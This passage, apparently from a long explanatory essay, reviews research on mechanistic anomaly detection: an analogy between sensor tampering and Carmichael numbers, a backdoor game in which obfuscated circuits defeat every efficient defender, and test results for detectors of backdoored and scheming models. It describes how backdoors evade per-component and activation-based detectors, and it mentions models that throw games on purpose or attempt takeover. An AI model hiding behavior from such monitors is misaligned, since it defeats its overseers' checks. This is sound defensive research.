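Christiano compares this to sensor tampering. Passing the test corresponds to a forecast that the diamond will appear on camera, a prime to a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number to a case of tampering. For numbers drawn at random, a pass is excellent evidence that the number is prime, because Carmichael numbers are very rare. But a pass can stop being evidence when the number comes from a search. A search for a number above 3 that passes for every $a$ and is divisible by 3 will first find 561, a Carmichael number, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. Likewise, if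 thieves become so skilled that few plans really protect the diamond, a search for plans with good footage will mostly find tampering. And if the predictor resembled Fermat's test, the original vault example's assumption that it "knows" about the tampering would be wrong.

Better tests exist, so the analogy is not a counterexample. The Rabin–Miller test checks intermediate powers as well as the final one. With $a = 2$, the number $2^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 561, as it would if 561 were prime. Halving the exponent gives $2^{280}$, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives $2^{140}$, which leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, one more than $8 \times 561$, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. A prime modulus allows only two such roots, 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime. Computing $2^{560}$ by repeated squaring can produce these values anyway, so one only needs to know what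 to look for. Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms for which people lack an efficient way to tell them apart.

This leaves open whether an automated process could find the better test. Mathematicians had Fermat's test for centuries before they found the stronger ones in the 1970s. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, might likewise find a predictor even if no one has a method for finding the matching detector. Christiano hoped the stronger test could be a short edit to the weaker one, such as an instruction to randomize certain parts of it. Finding the edit might then be no harder than finding the original test. He saw no obvious way to write such an edit, though he thought one might exist.

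He put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Such a claim would cover every possible circuit and have consequences for number theory and much else, so it is unlikely to be true. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for it while nobody can say exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct. But the 20% applies to a worst-case guarantee, and a detector could still work on the networks people actually train even if the general claim is false.

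### If the hope fails

If no efficient program can distinguish tampering from real protection, that would also undermine the alternatives to MAD. Training a reporter to answer questions honestly would not help, even with perfect labels, because there would be no efficient program for training to find. Interpretability has the same problem. A researcher who understood the predictor in some other sense still couldn't tell which plans it favored because of tampering.

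One fallback Christiano considered is to install so many sensors, and study their weaknesses so thoroughly, that tampering becomes harder than protecting the diamond. He found this scary because the most capable systems would still favor tampering, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them. A less demanding aim is to make it impossible to tamper by accident. Only a planner that was in some sense trying to tamper would then succeed, and perhaps a detector could pick up the attempt in the planner even if the predictor doesn't distinguish tampering from protecting the diamond. But the planner might also fail to distinguish them when it produces a tampering plan.

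His vaguest fallback relies on a difference between diamonds and primes. Whether a number is prime is close to a raw fact, with little internal structure, whereas a model that can forecast a burglary in detail presumably represents the thief, the vault and the cameras. If researchers could define what it means for a model to know what is going on, they could try to detect only the tampering the model knows about, and check separately that it knows enough. This seems the most natural reply to the Carmichael example, but it needs a definition of knowledge that can be applied to a network's weights.

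### Backdoor detection as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a version of the question that is precise enough for theorems. They treated backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. All the functions in the game come from a known class $\mathcal{F}$, take $n$ bits as input and return 0 or 1. The game runs as follows:

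1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must accept or reject.

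The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, which guessing achieves half the time. The defender also wins by default if $f^*$ breaks the rule in step 3. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker also chose the trigger, they could pick two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and nobody could tell which was backdoored.

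If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The best confidence the defender can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

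where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. When $\varepsilon$ is around $1/d$, the attacker can use $d$ inputs on which every pattern is available, begin with a random pattern, and flip only the value on the trigger. The result is another random pattern, no more suspicious than the first.

When $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, the defender can estimate what the original function would have returned on the suspect input. The defender labels random inputs with the function they received, learns a new function from these examples, and evaluates it on the suspect input. If the sample isn't too large, it will probably miss the few inputs on which the backdoored function misbehaves. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the received function's value there. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, samples of about 200 million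 inputs and enough repetitions reduce the defender's chance of losing to about 1.5 in 100,000.

This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from random examples, an efficient defender exists for it, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough.
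- The converse fails, at least in the "random oracle model", where every program can consult the same random function. Some classes there have an efficient defender but no efficient learner.
- Boolean circuits of polynomial size have no efficient defender, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, as most cryptographers believe.
- Decision trees of polynomial size have a defender that is as fast as a single evaluation of the tree, if the inputs are uniformly random.

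The theorem on circuits is the most worrying for MAD, because circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker begins with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they build a second circuit with an altered key that works on every other input, and hardcode the wrong answer for the trigger. Obfuscation then rewrites both circuits so that their code reveals nothing useful beyond their behavior. The two circuits differ on only one input out of $2^n$. Even with the complete circuit and the input in question, the defender does only negligibly better than guessing.

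ARC had expected this task to be much easier than finding a backdoor without the trigger, but the theorem shows that it can also be infeasible. As with the primes, a good test exists, since a short program could compare each input with the trigger, but no efficient defender can find that program from the obfuscated circuit.

### One proof of a mechanistic defense

The result for decision trees comes closest to a proof that MAD can work. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf $k$ branches deep receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of random inputs. The defender checks only the depth of the leaf that the suspect input reaches, and rejects the input if that leaf is too deep.

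Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. On the trigger, the original tree reaches a leaf at depth $j$ and the backdoored tree reaches one at depth $k$, and the two leaves give different answers. The trees therefore disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(j+k)}$ of all inputs. Since they may disagree on at most $10^{-12}$ of inputs, $j + k$ must be at least 40, so one of the leaves is at depth 20 or more. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf therefore almost certainly belongs to the backdoored tree, and the defender can see its depth without running the tree on any other input.

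For more complicated functions, a detector can easily look in the wrong place. Thomas Read found an example among Boolean formulas, which combine bits through AND and OR gates. The original formula returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored one also returns 1 when every bit but the last is 1. In its simplest form, the backdoored formula contains a long chain of ANDs that is true on the trigger and almost never otherwise, so a detector that checked each gate for rare inputs would catch it. Read rewrote the formula so that every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. It still computes the same function, but no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. This is a problem for any detector that scores a network's components one by one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

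The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that it is doubtful how much of this carries over to trained models. If a model misbehaves only when it concludes that training is over, its trigger was not chosen at random. A defender who learns a fresh copy of the model may also repeat the process that produced the problem. In the defender's favor, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, although trained networks are already hard for people to read. Developers can also observe the whole training process, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit example, anyone with the original key could easily spot the trigger.

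### When a slow model defines the anomaly

The game defines an anomaly clearly, since $f^*$ either differs from $f$ on the input or doesn't. ARC has looked for an equally clear definition for real models, in a setting it calls safe distillation. People have a slow model that they trust, which reasons at length before each answer. They train a fast model to give the same answers, but fear that it will stop doing so once deployed. If each question has a single acceptable answer, an anomaly is any input on which the fast model would answer differently from the slow one. The detector has to catch these inputs in about the running time of the fast model, so it cannot run the slow one.

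It might be possible to locate the part of the fast model that predicts the trusted answer, because the fast model must contain whatever it uses to match the slow model's answers. The rough plan was to do this by finding parts of the two models that play equivalent roles.

A former ARC researcher objects that there may be no equivalent parts to find. Suppose the slow model is minimax, which chooses a chess move by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game and so takes exponential time, and the fast model is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which branches of minimax's search tree. More realistic pairs have a similar problem. A fast model that answers in one pass through its layers may share few steps with a slow one that writes out long chains of reasoning,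 searches the web and asks people for advice.

The objection is convincing against the plan to match parts, but it does not rule out a detector that ignores minimax. In comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that an explanation of a chess network should let a program, given the rules of chess and the network's weights, estimate the chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing many games would take. If the network throws some games on purpose, the estimate should be lower for those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the network play badly in them. The program would never report that the network isn't trying. This version works without a slow model, but it requires an explanation of the network, which nobody has.

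### Finding the explanation

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) identified the search for explanations as the main technical risk in its plan. The simplest hope is that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, which for GPT-3 would allow 175 billion. The explanation might be built up alongside the model during training.

In the Game of Life, an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. Each cell in a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. These rules fit in about 200 bits, yet some regularity in the grid may be due to a particular pattern of 250 cells. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, are an easier case. They affect the averages only if they often arise by chance, so a search through random grids should find them about as fast as they appear. ARC conjectured that,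 in general, explaining a model's behavior takes no more computation than finding and running the model, but it had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample.

Obfuscation is a reason to search for a model's structure during training rather than afterwards. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, because extracting all of it from the finished network may be infeasible.

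### Estimates without samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up a narrower problem on which it could measure progress. It wants to estimate a network's average output from the weights, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would in the same computing time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why with the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs to find one such catastrophe. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three.

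The average of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples has an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every architecture and every setting of the weights, some explanation about as long as the list of weights lets a mechanistic estimator match or beat this accuracy in about the same time as sampling. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator may not extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to the rest. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred of the inputs checked, out of $2^n$. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return only $100/2^n$ until it is given a reason for a higher estimate.

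ARC now has a method that beats sampling for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends covariance propagation to correlations among three or more quantities. It studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, with wide layers and random weights. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

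These networks are untrained, however, which makes them easier to analyze. In random weights, the correlations among many units at once tend to be small enough to ignore, but training can make them large. By late 2025, ARC had made only partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second was trained, and it had not yet extended the method to narrow networks or transformers, the architecture behind language models.

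*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports experiments on small transformers with one to four layers. Hilton's team tried to estimate the probability that a model would rank a chosen word first, when that probability was below one in 100,000. Their best method based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

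An accurate average would still not be a detector for individual outputs. Christiano suggests that one way to turn an estimator into an alarm is to have it estimate, for each incident, the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. But an investigation could itself be fooled, so he goes back to the causes behind the observations, which is the problem MAD was meant to solve. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, MAD is now an optional part of ARC's plan and "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

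Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that its plan is a bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and says that if the plan fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as picking out the second-largest number in a list. ARC only partly understands some of these models, including one with 432 parameters.

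## Detectors built so far and their results

Nobody can yet fully explain a trained network, so existing detectors use simpler proxies to judge whether an output was produced for the same reason as trusted outputs. Most compare the network's activations with those that trusted inputs produce. A newer kind makes small changes to the network's weights and checks whether a new output and the trusted outputs change in the same way. Both kinds do very well on some tests and poorly on others.

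### Distance from the trusted activations

Each layer of a language model turns an input into a list of several thousand activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Trusted inputs form a cloud of points. The simplest detector measures how far a new point lies from the middle of this cloud. Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this purpose, because some activations vary far more than others and many of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. If the trusted activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of a new point $h$ is

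$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

Take a layer with only two units. On trusted inputs, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always move together. One new input gives the activations $(2, 2)$ and another gives $(2, -2)$. Both points are about 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, and each activation by itself is only two standard deviations from its average. The Mahalanobis distances are very different:

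$$d(2,2) = \sqrt{\frac{4 + 4 - 2(0.9)(4)}{1 - 0.9^2}} \approx 2.1, \qquad d(2,-2) = \sqrt{\frac{4 + 4 + 2(0.9)(4)}{1 - 0.9^2}} \approx 8.9.$$

The point $(2,-2)$ is much further away because it breaks the usual relation between the units. A detector of this kind treats an unusual internal state as a sign of an unusual mechanism. This is a much weaker idea than the Alignment Research Center's, since the detector doesn't test whether the unusual activations affect the output.

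The local outlier factor scores the same activations by comparing the density of trusted points around the new point with the density around its nearest trusted neighbors. This helps when the trusted points form separate clusters. A point in the gap between two clusters may be close to the overall mean, and so have a small Mahalanobis distance, even though no trusted points lie there.

Quantum entropy is an offline score, so it needs a batch of unlabeled inputs. It rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction. If the batch then varies much more in one direction than in the others, some of those inputs may share a new mechanism, so the score gives extra weight to distance along that direction.

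Attribution patching gives a detector something closer to a measure of mechanism than the activations themselves. It estimates how far the model's answer would shift toward "Yes" or "No" if an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between words) produced its average output instead of its actual one. Activations that don't influence the answer don't contribute to these estimates. A detector can compare each layer's list of effects, one for each head, with the lists from trusted inputs.

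### Alice-like and Bob-like names

Johnston and colleagues tested all of these on "quirky" language models. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer as well as they can when a question mentions a character with an "Alice-like" name, and to follow a faulty rule when the name is "Bob-like". In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. Other tasks cover city populations, hemispheres, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (whether one statement follows from another).

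Bob's rule often gives the right answer. For example, both characters say no when asked whether 12 + 14 is 50. Questions where the characters agree are a fair test of the central idea, because they reach the same output in different ways. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on questions where the characters would disagree, so it was not simply detecting wrong answers.

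In the original 2023 experiments, the detector averaged 0.95 across tasks, but it may have been responding to names. Every normal prompt said "Alice" and every quirky one said "Bob", and EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that ran both rounds of experiments, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by detecting which name was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter with the twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored better only on modular addition, and it scored much worse on many other tasks. This version may not remove the problem completely, because the model still has to sort names into two kinds, and a detector could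 respond to that sorting rather than to the faulty rule.

The table gives the AUROC of one online and one offline detector on each task. The online detector applies the local outlier factor to activations, and the offline detector applies quantum entropy to them. Both combine their scores across layers.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
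| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Language inference | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
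| Average | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The arithmetic scores are nearly perfect. On the other five tasks, the detectors' scores on Llama average about 0.56 online and 0.58 offline, not much better than chance. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, language inference or science questions, so the detectors had little to find on those three tasks. The science questions were also flawed, because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Llama did learn to answer population and sentiment questions differently for the two characters, but the detectors still did badly on them, apart from the offline score of 0.79 on sentiment.

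EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* calls the Llama results "discouraging". It concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably detect, and says the group is giving MAD a lower priority for now. Llama is the more capable of the two models, and it would be a serious problem if detection generally got harder as models improved. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work that found anomalies easier to detect in larger models.

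The detectors' successes and failures follow a fairly simple pattern. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice activations and the average Bob activations by the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

No detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. At 0.01, the two averages are only a tenth as far apart as the typical spread of the activations, so the change from one rule to the other is obscured by the other differences between questions. An operator can't compute $S$ in advance, because that requires labeled examples of the misbehavior. EleutherAI looked at one substitute that needs no labels, the variance of the model's output scores, but it correlated only modestly with $S$ ($R^2 = 0.21$). An operator whose detector raises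 no alarm therefore can't easily tell whether the model is behaving normally or the detector doesn't work.

Running several activation-based detectors at once wouldn't help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a short list of features, and the detector counted the features that no trusted input had activated.

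The attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. In one case, language inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 on attribution features and 0.51 on activations. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat the activation baselines, and that combining the two kinds of feature did not help. In that round of tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.87 with activations alone and 0.85 with both. This is disappointing for MAD, since attribution comes closer than activations to measuring a mechanism.

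An operator would have to choose a method and layer without labeled anomalies to show which works best for each task. The choice can matter a great deal. On Llama's sentiment questions, one attribution detector scored 0.81 at layer 31 but 0.32 when it combined all the layers. Having a rough idea of what to look for did not help much. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier on activations, to tell common misconceptions from true statements, hoping it would also respond to Bob's mistakes, but it averaged 0.64 on Mistral.

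### Whether trusted examples account for an output

Keenan and colleagues make small changes to a model's weights and look at how its outputs change, rather than comparing activations. Outputs that rely on the same machinery should get worse together when that machinery is damaged. For example, if a small change to the weights damages the part of an image classifier that recognizes wings, the classifier will become less confident about most airplanes. Its confidence should barely change for a picture that it labels an airplane only because of a planted checkerboard.

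The method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take a random walk through nearby settings, which gives perhaps a thousand slightly altered copies of the network. Two forces limit the walk. One pulls it back towards the original weights, and the other pulls it towards weights that work well on clean data.
2. For each altered copy, compute the loss on every trusted example. The loss measures how far the copy has moved away from the answer that the original network gave.
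3. Compute the loss on the new input $x^*$ in the same way, using the original network's own answer $\hat{y}^*$. Nobody needs to know the correct answer.
4. Correlate the losses on $x^*$ with the losses on each trusted example, average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

In symbols, with $w$ for the altered weights and $\ell$ for the loss, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(x^*) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{z \in D} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\; \ell(x^*, \hat{y}^*; w)\big).$$

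In an invented example, four altered copies have losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted airplane. On a new, ordinary airplane their losses are 2, 4, 1 and 5, which rise and fall with the trusted ones, giving a correlation of about 0.85. On the checkerboard picture the losses are 2, 5, 5 and 2. This picture is also sensitive to changes in the weights, but to different changes, so the correlation with the trusted airplane's losses is zero.

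For images, Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, because a normal airplane image's losses should correlate with those of other airplanes but not necessarily with those of frogs. Another version replaces the ordinary correlation with one that also falls when the two sets of losses differ in size or spread. This helps because planted behavior tends to be fragile, so its losses jump more when the weights change.

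#### Why planted behavior should stand out

The theoretical case for the method depends on the shape of the trusted loss, which is the total loss on trusted examples as a function of the weights. Small weight changes in sharp directions quickly increase this loss, while even large changes in flat directions barely affect it. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behavior intact, or routine testing would expose it, so whoever plants it should end up storing it mostly in flat directions.

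To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

$$\mathrm{Cov} \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\, g'_i}{\beta \lambda_i + \gamma},$$

where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the slopes of the two losses along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, which is large for sharp directions and small for flat ones. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two pulls on the random walk. If a trusted example had slopes only in sharp directions and a backdoored input had slopes only in flat ones, each term in the sum would contain a zero, and the losses would have no covariance at all.

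Real slopes separate less neatly, so Keenan and colleagues derived a weaker condition, which requires a certain quantity to exceed 1 for detection to succeed. They checked it on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyze completely. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared slope for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored inputs. The quantity was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly.

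The derivation also assumes that the trusted loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained weights. This isn't true of real neural networks, so Keenan and colleagues present the derivation as geometric intuition. A more basic limitation is that a mechanism lies in flat directions if the model doesn't rely on it for trusted inputs, whether or not it is harmful.

#### Results on images and text

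The image tests covered seven backdoor attacks and four datasets. They used a score called the Defense Effectiveness Rating, or DER:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{drop in attack success} - \text{drop in accuracy}\big).$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5, and stopping an attack that would otherwise always work, with no loss of accuracy, scores 1. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best online version of the influence method averaged 0.93. The best earlier defense, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends other images into the input and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes. When the influence method could compare a whole batch of test images, it reached 0.97.

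These averages include some failures. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, two of the three online versions scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing. The results also depend heavily on how common the trigger was in training. When only 0.1% of the training images contained it, the best online version averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest rival, and the offline version reached 0.70. For an attack that always works, a score of 0.63 would mean preventing about a quarter of attempts without reducing accuracy. Part of the drop may come from how the score measures prevention, because a backdoor that was rare in training may work less often, leaving fewer successful attacks to prevent.

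All the image scores for this method use the threshold that gave the highest DER. Keenan and colleagues did the same for STRIP and the other detector that judges individual inputs, so the comparison with those two is fair. But finding the best threshold requires knowing which test images contain the trigger. In practice, an operator would have to set the threshold another way, such as by accepting false alarms on 5% of the trusted examples, and the results would probably be worse.

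For language models, Keenan and colleagues report AUROC, which avoids this problem. They fine-tuned models to give a hostile reply when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. In a harder test, the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. They compared their method with four detectors that use activations.

| Condition for the hostile reply | Model | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Influence |
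|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Marker, after 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Marker, after 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The result in the last row is the most impressive. The model has to work out the user's job from the text, so no single word reveals the behavior, and the Mahalanobis detector performs close to chance. The influence method still detects nearly all cases of the behavior. Keenan and colleagues note that adversaries can also evade activation-based detectors.

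They also tried a quirky model on addition, and their offline version separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. This adds less than it seems to, because activation-based detectors already get addition right when the test questions are harder than the trusted ones and use new names. Here the difficulty was the same throughout, and the only names were Alice and Bob. It is not yet known how the influence method would do on the population or sentiment questions that the other detectors failed on with Llama.

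The influence method tolerates a little bad behavior in the trusted set. On an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues put the trigger into 5% of the trusted examples. This lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version and from 1.00 to 0.88 for the version that averages within classes. Adding examples with a different trigger made almost no difference. The trusted set can also be small, since 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.99.

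However, the method takes a lot of compute, because each new input has to go through every altered copy of the network. With 1,000 copies of Gemma 2 2B, this took about 12 seconds per input, against about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 26 seconds. Image classifiers needed only 0.12 seconds, and using 250 copies cut this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of performance. ARC hoped for a detector that takes about as much compute to run as the model, but on language models this method takes far more. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based monitor on every input, with a low threshold for flagging, and using their method to check the flagged inputs.

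### Later detectors for language models and robots

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 return to activations but look for changes that a plain distance would miss. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with an imitation of it. They take a publicly available model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but learns nothing about a behavior that none of them sets off. On a new prompt, the score adds up the differences in direction between the two models' activations, layer by layer:

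$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big).$$

The same 518 groups of prompts were scored on every suspect model, and each resulting ranking was graded by how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 for a perfect order. One model had learned to quote Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Its ranking scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. Prompts that set off the behavior scored some 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored about four above. Another model slanted its answers only when someone claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. For that model, prompts that set off the behavior scored only seven standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored four above.

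Haselhorst and colleagues have a somewhat different purpose from MAD's. They want to help an auditor discover what a hidden behavior is about, so they welcome high scores on prompts that merely resemble the trigger. Those scores would be false alarms in a detector that judges individual outputs.

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for robots controlled by a model that takes camera images and spoken or written instructions as input. One part of the detector learns what the model's internal representation of its input normally looks like. Another learns to predict how each layer normally changes the representation it receives, and raises an alarm when the actual change differs too much from the prediction. The researchers fitted the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others against three kinds of backdoor.

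| Effect of the backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the robot fail at its task | 100% | 0.57% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| Makes the robot open its gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

For the last two backdoors, the part that models the input caught more attacks on familiar tasks, while the part that models the changes between layers caught more on new ones. This fits the idea behind MAD quite well, since a new task changes what the model represents but may leave how it processes those representations much the same. However, the detector chooses which pair of layers to monitor by examining an earlier run that it has flagged and confirmed as an attack, so these results don't show how well the part that models changes would detect a first attack.

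### What a planted behavior can show

Planting a behavior in a model to test detectors may itself make the behavior easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 "model organisms", models that researchers had deliberately trained to have some peculiarity. Training on a narrow topic left traces in the activations even on unrelated text, and an automated investigator could often infer the topic from them. These traces were far stronger than those of ordinary chat training, which suggests that detectors have an easier task with such models than with a flaw that emerged from broad and varied training. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of future model organisms.

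Activation-based detectors improved on Gemma as the model saw more examples of the backdoor. On Llama, they generally did worst where the model had learned Bob's rule only weakly. The influence method lost most of its advantage on images when the trigger was rare in training. A test in which the planted behavior is frequent and well learned therefore probably overstates how well a detector would do against behavior that training had produced only a few times, by accident.

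Erik Jenner raises a different objection in a post on experimental work in MAD. A backdoored model has misbehaved many times during training, but people worry that a scheming model would misbehave "zero-shot", without ever having done so in training. Some defenses work only in the first case. For instance, further training on trusted data can remove a backdoor, but it would make no sense against a scheming model, which has been training on such data all along and behaving well on it. More broadly, Jenner worries that every test with a known right answer may be a poor guide to real cases. He hopes to reduce this risk by using many different tests and looking for methods that pass all of them.

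Natural cases could be easier in some respects. An attacker tries to keep a backdoor hidden, whereas ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything. A takeover attempt might also involve much more unusual computation than a stock reply to a marker. This is speculation, and the experiments so far provide little evidence about it.

Political censorship in released Chinese models is the closest these papers come to a natural case, since Haselhorst and colleagues did not plant it. On Qwen2.5, where only two of the 518 groups of prompts were relevant, their ranking scored 0.54 with one version of the score and 0.30 with the other, compared with 0.16 for a random order. Both results beat a random order, but they are weaker than those for the Harry Potter model. A developer may still have trained in this censorship on purpose, so it doesn't answer Jenner's objection.

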